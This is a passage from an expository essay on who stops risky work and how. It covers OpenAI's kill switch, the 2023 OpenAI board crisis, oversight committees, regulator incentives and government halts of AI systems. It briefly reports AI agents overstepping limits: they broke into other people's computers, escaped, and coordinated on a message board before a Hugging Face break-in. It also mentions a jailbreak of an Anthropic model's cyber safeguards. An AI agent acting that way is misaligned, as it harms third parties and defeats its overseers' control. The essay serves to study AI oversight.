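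Workers are more willing to pull the cord when it brings help and when managers expect them to use it. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up a joint factory with General Motors in California in the 1980s, recalled in a 2010 article that a GM colleague was astonished that Toyota would give the factory's workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it was giving them an obligation to stop it. Following an instruction takes less courage than using a right that a manager would prefer workers not to use.

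Energy companies have similar rules for dangerous work. US offshore regulations require operators to give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. A designated person decides when work can resume. Department of Energy contractors must also let workers stop work over serious hazards, but workers must use this power in a "justifiable and responsible manner". That condition discourages frivolous stops but could also make an anxious worker hesitate.

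Even so, people often hold back. Phillip Ragain and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 workers and reported in 2011 that the workers stepped in only about two times in five when they saw something unsafe. One common reason was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. The survey covered everyday interventions between colleagues, so it is weak evidence about formal stops, but an AI researcher who halts a colleague's experiment could expect a similar reaction.

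In November 2026 OpenAI introduced its nearest equivalent to the cord, a system called Control Room. Each research job has an identification number, and a model can't produce output for a job unless Control Room confirms that the job still has permission to run. After someone orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests, so an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling the system (Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*).

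Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It is unclear whether a researcher can stop another team's job, which would be the real test of stop authority. The kill switch would have helped little on 20 September if the responders spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

OpenAI has not published how often people use Control Room or how many stops turn out to be mistaken, which would help outsiders judge it. At the Kentucky plant, most pulls of the cord ended without a stoppage, and managers accepted this so that they would hear about problems early. If OpenAI's staff almost never ordered a stop, it could be because the models were behaving well or because people were afraid to interrupt expensive work.

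### Who has to prove the case, and for how long

Before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI has moved towards requiring proof of safety from those who want to proceed. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

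OpenAI's guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and let staff record dissents. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse isn't confined to one level of management. Each extra approver makes a harmful run less likely to go ahead but a good one more likely to be blocked. If three people judge independently and each wrongly judges a harmful run safe 16% of the time, all three approve it 0.4% of the time. But if each wrongly objects to a good run 16% of the time, at least one blocks it about 40% of the time. In practice the three would read the same documents, so the protection would be weaker than these figures suggest.

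The right burden of proof depends on how long the stop will last. Suppose that pausing a run costs $5 million a day and would certainly prevent a possible harm of $100 million. Under the rule for one person's choice, a one-day pause is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above about 5%, an 11-day pause if it is above about 35%, and a two-month pause if it is above 75%. It therefore makes sense to let one worried engineer stop a run for a day on slight evidence, and to ask for more evidence before extending the stop. But if the possible harm were $10 billion, even the two-month pause would be worthwhile at a 3% chance, so the people who wanted to continue should still have to prove their case.

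Managers have a reason to resist a stop from the start if it has no review date. A company could let any team member halt a run for 24 hours, after which someone who isn't responsible for the schedule would have to extend the halt or end it. A release is simpler to delay than a run that is already using thousands of chips, but a launch may involve customers and advertising, so the company should invite objections well before the launch date.

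People who stop work also need protection when they are wrong. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report problems, and an engineer who halts a run over a false alarm may not have reported anything. The company could promise to judge her on what she knew at the time and to punish only reckless or dishonest stops. The 30-minute rule gives some of this protection, because a responder who pauses a run because she can't rule out a serious problem is following instructions.

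### Delay, rivals and the antitrust suit

A halt can also do harm. If a new model would help doctors diagnose an illness earlier, patients may die because of a month's delay, and nobody will know which ones. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which is sensible when a limited fix is enough. For example, a company could release a model without access to outside tools while it investigates a problem with those tools.

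One company may stop while its rivals continue. When OpenAI described its two-week pause in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

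AI companies have written concerns about competition into their safety rules. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while others raced ahead.

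Kaplan's argument is stronger when the fear is that somebody will eventually build an uncontrollable system, since one company's pause may only change who builds it. It is weaker when a company's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, because stopping them prevents that harm whatever its rivals do. The September pause mainly addressed this second kind of danger.

Companies could share the burden of caution by slowing down together, but that may be illegal. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini then filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

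US antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, and companies may act alike if each decides for itself. A public promise to match a rival gives the subscribers evidence to cite, although Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind only endorsed Amodei's essay and did not make a similar promise. The lawsuit is a much weaker argument against a pause that one company orders after its own monitor detects an escaping agent.

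Thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models while OpenAI was being cautious, but not announce or promise this, because of the legal risk. Staying silent might protect Anthropic in court, but it would make the restraint harder for OpenAI to rely on. Thezvi also argued that companies face no antitrust problem when they agree to something in response to a law or a lawsuit. Companies can rely on this argument more safely for a rule that the law requires than for a voluntary deal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, and its lawyers will have to distinguish common safety tests from an agreement about how fast to release products. Until then, an executive who wants to stop a run would be wise to write down the company's own safety reasons before discussing it with a competitor.

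## How do board members decide?

OpenAI's board can reverse a chief executive's decision to release a model and can dismiss him. In November 2023 four directors dismissed Sam Altman, but staff and investors forced his return within five days, without a court ruling.

### What directors owe

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts hold directors to two main duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in the organisation's interest rather than their own.

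Under the business judgement rule, judges presume that directors were informed, honest and disinterested unless someone shows otherwise, and they don't normally ask whether a decision was wise. The rule protects a director who votes for a delay that costs the company $500 million if she read the test results, had no personal stake and believed the delay was right. It also protects a colleague who took the same steps and voted for the release.

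Directors can get into more trouble for failing to look for problems. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety issues. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk so central to the business, and that making no effort is a breach of their duty of loyalty.

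By analogy, directors of an AI company should get regular reports on model safety and respond to serious warnings. But most successful claims of this kind involve broken laws, and judges have been reluctant to punish directors for ignoring a lawful business risk. The release that worries the hospital engineer breaks no law. A board that ignored her might therefore face little legal danger unless the company had also violated its published safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires it to follow.

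### Why liability is seldom the main threat

Insurers usually pay when directors settle. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders relied on *Marchand* to sue the directors, who settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers covered. In a search covering 1980 to 2005, the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in which outside directors of listed US companies had paid out of their own pockets. But insurance doesn't cover proven deliberate fraud, and it can run out if the company collapses.

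A director is more likely to lose her reputation, her seat and a lot of time. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by claiming that the directors would breach their duties if they didn't resign and OpenAI fell apart. The claim was doubtful, but a director who hears it during a crisis can't wait for a judge to reject it. More than two years after the dismissal, a jury watched her recorded testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

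The threat was doubtful because OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit, which controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the jury that nonprofit directors owe fidelity to the mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it, according to Piedmont Exedra. They can therefore lawfully make a choice that costs investors a lot of money. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, the power to hold its directors to the mission lies mainly with state attorneys general.

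Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since October 2025. Their directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law doesn't let those people sue over how directors balance these interests, so the hospital's patients couldn't use this duty to challenge a release.

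### What OpenAI's directors knew

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, worked elsewhere and held no shares in OpenAI.

The outside directors had their own reasons to doubt what Altman told them. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board being told little. In a 2024 podcast, she said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

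Some of these complaints concerned releases. OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board to review new models, but Microsoft, its largest investor, tried out a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the court that this model was not a huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents" for later ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

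Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly to Altman. He thought the outside directors should dismiss Altman, and at their request he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

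The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In one section, he accused Altman of misreporting a company lawyer's opinion on whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever hadn't asked the lawyer, and two years later he still didn't know whether the review had taken place. He said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people he named, and that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

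Suppose a director thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that witnesses are right 80% of the time. One witness raises the chance that it is true to 80%, and a second, independent witness raises it to 94%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 80%. The directors also had their own experience to draw on. Murati later testified similarly under oath, saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But the directors could have interviewed more of the people in the memo before they voted.

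Toner may have been right about Altman, but she also had a personal stake. That October she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she says that Altman then misled other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director and at one point supported her removal.

### Why they acted quickly and in secret

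The directors expected Altman to defeat them if he had any warning. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the outside directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". In 2024, Toner gave the same reason for secrecy.

Secrecy also left them without allies. They could have used more time to check the memo, agree on a public explanation, secure a successor's support and prepare Microsoft, but each extra person they told might have warned Altman. In an invented example, suppose that acting at once had a 30% chance of removing Altman for good, and that two more weeks of preparation would have raised it to 60% if nothing leaked, while a leak would have made the removal fail. Preparing would then have been better unless the chance of a leak was above 50%. The directors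 seem to have thought a leak very likely, or to have seen little need to prepare. Sutskever's testimony supports the second explanation, since he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the announcement only minutes before the public did.

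Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" instead of giving its own AI teams the computing power, according to GeekWire. He said he couldn't get a clear answer from the board about its reasons. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's team, California Insider reported from internal documents shown in court. Nadella feared that OpenAI's employees would leave in large numbers, according to The American Bazaar, and he called the board's conduct "amateur city".

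Meanwhile, McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". The board still gave staff no details. Altman's biographer Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that the directors felt unable to reveal that much of their evidence came from Murati. If so, they damaged their own credibility to protect a source. Murati joined the executives who wanted Altman back.

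The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a legal point, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might do more good by closing a dangerous company than by running it. But it was a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company, many of whom were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion. Destroying OpenAI also might not have made anyone safer, because the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft.

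That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever opposed it, and Anthropic raised practical obstacles that soon ended the talks. On Sunday night the board chose a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned.

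Sutskever signed it too. He wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions, and at the trial he said he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He has said that he wasn't worried about his own shares. His reversal is poor evidence that he had stopped believing his memo, because he had since learned what the removal would do to the company.

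Late on 21 November the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman would not get their board seats back immediately, and the new board would commission an outside investigation.

### Were they right?

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Altman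 rejoined the board that month.

Conduct that doesn't require a dismissal may still justify one, so the summary of WilmerHale's review is consistent with a reasonable board either dismissing Altman or keeping him. OpenAI's supporters nevertheless take the summary as a vindication of Altman. The directors who commissioned the review also had to stabilise the company, and outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence without the full report.

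The case for the dismissal is that a part-time board depends on its chief executive for information and can't oversee the company if it can't trust that information. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. Directors in that position don't have to prove that any single deception was grave. On this reading, the board made a defensible decision but explained it too poorly for others to defend it.

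Altman denies that he was dishonest. He told the court that the ouster was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). His best argument is that the directors never put the accusations to him, that some of the accusations were secondhand, and that a warning or a formal investigation would have been a smaller first step. The directors could reply that Altman would have rallied his staff just as fast if they had only suspended him.

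Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson in The Economist in May 2024. They stood by their decision but concluded that an AI company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not make engineers work for his successor or make Microsoft keep supplying computers. These limits on the board's power explain the outcome better than Altman's character does, because the employees' letter would probably have succeeded even if every accusation against him was true. But the limits don't show that the board was bound to lose. The directors gave employees no evidence to weigh against their loyalty and their shares, so nobody knows how many would have signed if they had seen some.

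In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. The court did not have to decide whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman, and the trial did not settle that question.

### How far safety was the reason

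The directors did not dismiss Altman to stop a dangerous model. According to WilmerHale's summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Shear said within days that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, and Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause.

Safety was nevertheless a large part of why the directors cared about honesty. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether the board had meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". At the trial, Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. Schizer was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one.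 He said no board could accept this, even if the model proved safe.

So the directors were worried that future warnings might never reach them. This is a respectable reason to replace a chief executive, but it is much harder to explain to frightened employees than a failed safety test, and it gave the directors no obvious deadline that week.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to delay a release, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. He has said the committee covers risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that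 damage people's mental health, according to Fortune (2025).

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, examines one by one. The committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, can require safety measures, up to halting a release. Directors of the commercial company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

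Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that a board-level safety power at OpenAI works, but it is hard to judge because the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI lost by waiting. If the committee only held up minor products for a week, that wouldn't show it could hold up a flagship model for three months.

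Still, it is easier for a board to delay a release than to dismiss a leader. A delay doesn't force employees to choose between two leaders, and it doesn't affect their shares or the company's computers. Four directors who had doubted a safety review in 2023 could have demanded the documents and held back the model if they had known about it in time.

The committee's weak point is still its access to information. According to OpenAI, company leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, so it depends largely on the people it oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. It is unclear whether anyone told them about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "ensures safety"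 and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit is supposed to have the final say.

The two boards also overlap almost completely. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second such director by late October. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A long halt could hurt their businesses, though they may still be fair-minded.

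Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, appears to fill the promised seat. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September, and will observe the commercial company's board without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

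He faces a version of the choice between resigning and staying. His reputation for independence makes the committee more credible, which helps OpenAI whether or not he wins any arguments. He wrote that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee would meet that standard more easily if it published a short account of each delay after the model's release.

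### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders power over its board rather than over its releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed the portion of the board that the trustees elect to grow in stages to a majority.

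| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Requiring safety measures or halting a release | Electing and removing directors |
| Who chooses its members | The nonprofit's board | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Financial independence | Most members also sit on the commercial company's board | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic |
| Information it receives | Leaders' briefings on safety tests for major releases | Notice of major corporate changes and some safety decisions |
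| Known use | Two formal requests for delay | Appointing directors |

The trustees serve one-year terms. Christiano was one of the first five and left in 2024 to work for the US government. The trust's appointments to the board include software CEO Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Both are experienced executives, and neither is known mainly for work on AI safety. The trust isn't known to have removed a director or publicly opposed a decision by the company.

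Trustees who learned of a dangerous release three weeks ahead could do little about it directly. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and the directors or their replacements would then have to overrule the chief executive. The trust is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a board that has stopped asking about safety. The directors it appoints also know that the trustees can remove them, which may affect how they vote even if the trustees do nothing.

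Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic reasoned that the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. But trustees who forced out a popular chief executive would face the same kind of pressure from staff and investors that OpenAI's directors faced, and Anthropic's investors would also have a lawful way to abolish the trust.

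## How do regulators decide to stop a system?

OpenAI's staff and investors forced its directors to reinstate the chief executive they had dismissed, but those groups can't remove a regulator. An official who orders a halt still faces other risks, such as public blame if the system was safe, a lawsuit, a minister's anger, or being unable to get a job in the industry later.

### Two errors and the blame for each

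A regulator can allow a system that does harm, or stop one that would have been safe. The model of one person's choice applies here too, with *q* as the chance of danger, *H* as the harm and *W* as the cost of a needless halt. If a halt prevents all the harm, it is worthwhile when

q > W/(W + H)

If *H* is 9 and *W* is 1, the official should order a halt once the chance of danger exceeds 10%.

An official who wants to protect herself weighs the blame she would face instead of the public's losses. If she expects equal blame for either error, her threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and she wrongly allows every system whose chance of danger is between 10% and 50%. At 30%, for example, the expected public loss is 2.7 if the system runs and 0.7 if she stops it. If she expects 19 times as much blame for a disaster as for a needless halt, her threshold drops to 5% and she stops some systems that should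 run.

Drug regulators seem to have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guards its reputation for protecting the public, and that a bad approval damages that reputation more than a slow one. Reporters can find the families of people killed by an approved drug, but when a good drug arrives a year late, the relatives of patients who died waiting seldom know that it would have saved them.

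The blame shifts when patients organise. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and when wealthier groups represented the patients. Deadlines may also affect approval decisions. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a legal deadline later had more safety problems, although FDA staff disputed the data.

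AI may differ from drugs because companies can usually release a model without approval, whereas a new drug stays off the market until an official approves it. If an AI model does harm, no official will have approved it. But an official who halts the model takes a working product away from people who notice the same day. This would lead AI regulators to halt too few systems. Driverless cars may be an exception, since their mistakes are often caught on video.

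### Thalidomide, an earthquake and the 737 MAX

Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month when the drug company Merrell applied, in September 1960, to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law let a company start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and Merrell contacted her or her superiors about 50 times. After reading a report that the drug might damage nerves, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, including 17 in the United States by the FDA's count. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

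Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide because the law required Merrell to show the drug was safe, and its application didn't. She had no evidence of birth defects at the time. Her superiors backed her, and few people would remember the delay if the drug had been harmless, so her personal risk was probably smaller than her fame suggests.

Italian earthquake experts faced much more serious consequences. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened residents of L'Aquila. On 31 March, members of a national risk commission met there, and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.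 An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

The case was about officials reassuring the public, although many news reports said that the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Swarms of small tremors seldom lead to a large earthquake, so evacuating the city would probably have been the wrong decision. But officials could easily have told people that nobody could rule out a large one, and some families said that the official statements had persuaded relatives to stay indoors. A regulator who is unsure whether to halt a system should therefore also look for a warning that is easy to give and causes little disruption.

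The first verdict may also have encouraged false alarms. In January 2013, three months after the verdict, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany warned of a possible earthquake. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, but no large earthquake came. The officials may have been protecting themselves, or they may just have taken the risk more seriously after L'Aquila.

After Boeing's 737 MAX first crashed, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in an internal analysis that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. It let the plane keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the plane the next day and European regulators followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had no basis to ground it. The FAA grounded the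 plane on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

Even without new evidence, the FAA's risk of blame changed once most other countries had grounded the plane. It would have shared the blame for a needless grounding with dozens of other regulators, but would have been almost alone in taking the blame for a third crash. An official protecting herself would wait and then follow the others, but so would an honest one who thought foreign regulators might know something she didn't. The public record doesn't show which of these happened at the FAA.

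### Four halts of AI systems

Governments have ordered several halts of AI systems. The table compares four of them.

| Halt | From trigger to order | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | 10 days after a data breach | ChatGPT for users in Italy | Lifted after four weeks, on conditions |
| California and Cruise, 2023 | 22 days after a crash | Cruise's driverless cars in the state | Cruise never got its driverless permits back |
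| United States and Anthropic, June 2026 | 1 day after a call from Amazon | Two models, worldwide | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| California and Waymo, November 2026 | 5 days after the latest incident | Waymo's driverless cars on the state's freeways | No end date |

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. He acted alone under an urgency procedure, and the order would lapse unless the authority's four-member panel confirmed it within a month, according to Il Foglio (2023). The panel confirmed it on 8 April.

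The authority could check much of its evidence by looking at the service. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision by the same authority, recalls that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13. European privacy law lets a regulator limit a company's data processing if it has broken the rules, without first proving how much damage the breach did. The authority could therefore be fairly sure of a breach while knowing little about *H*.

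Economists' estimates of *W* differ. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the ban roughly halved Italian programmers' output for two working days. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, while inexperienced ones produced slightly more and better work. Investors seem to have expected larger losses. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones.

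Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians got around the ban with software that hides a user's location. If such workarounds mean that a halt prevents only half the harm, an official with the figures above should wait until the chance of danger is about 18%, not 10%.

The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly called the ban disproportionate. On 11 April the authority set out nine measures and offered to suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out seven of them, including a privacy notice, an age gate and a way for people to object to the use of their data (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023)). ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Italy lacked jurisdiction over the company, according to PPC Land (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative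 AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the temporary ban, unlike the fine, changed the product within weeks.

### Robotaxis in California

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging. The DMV got the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and misleading information from Cruise.

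A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video of the accident over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging. It found no proof that they intended to deceive. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Officials rely on a company for most of their evidence, so an official who discovers that it left out the worst part of an accident has good reason to raise her estimate of every other risk. After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

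The California DMV took narrower action against Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Rules the DMV had adopted in April let it restrict part of a company's service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), so Waymo could continue more than half a million weekly trips on other roads.

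Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but the DMV also had earlier incidents to consider. Seven Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes in May, and the company had recalled its fleet, updated the software and returned to freeways in July. Because that repair failed, the November incidents are stronger evidence of danger than they would have been alone.

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the same figure. If that holds on freeways, the ban may cause some injuries by moving passengers into ordinary cars. But an average over all roads is weak evidence of the risk to workers in a closed lane. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The DMV announced the order on 17 November, six days after issuing it.

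### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

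The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

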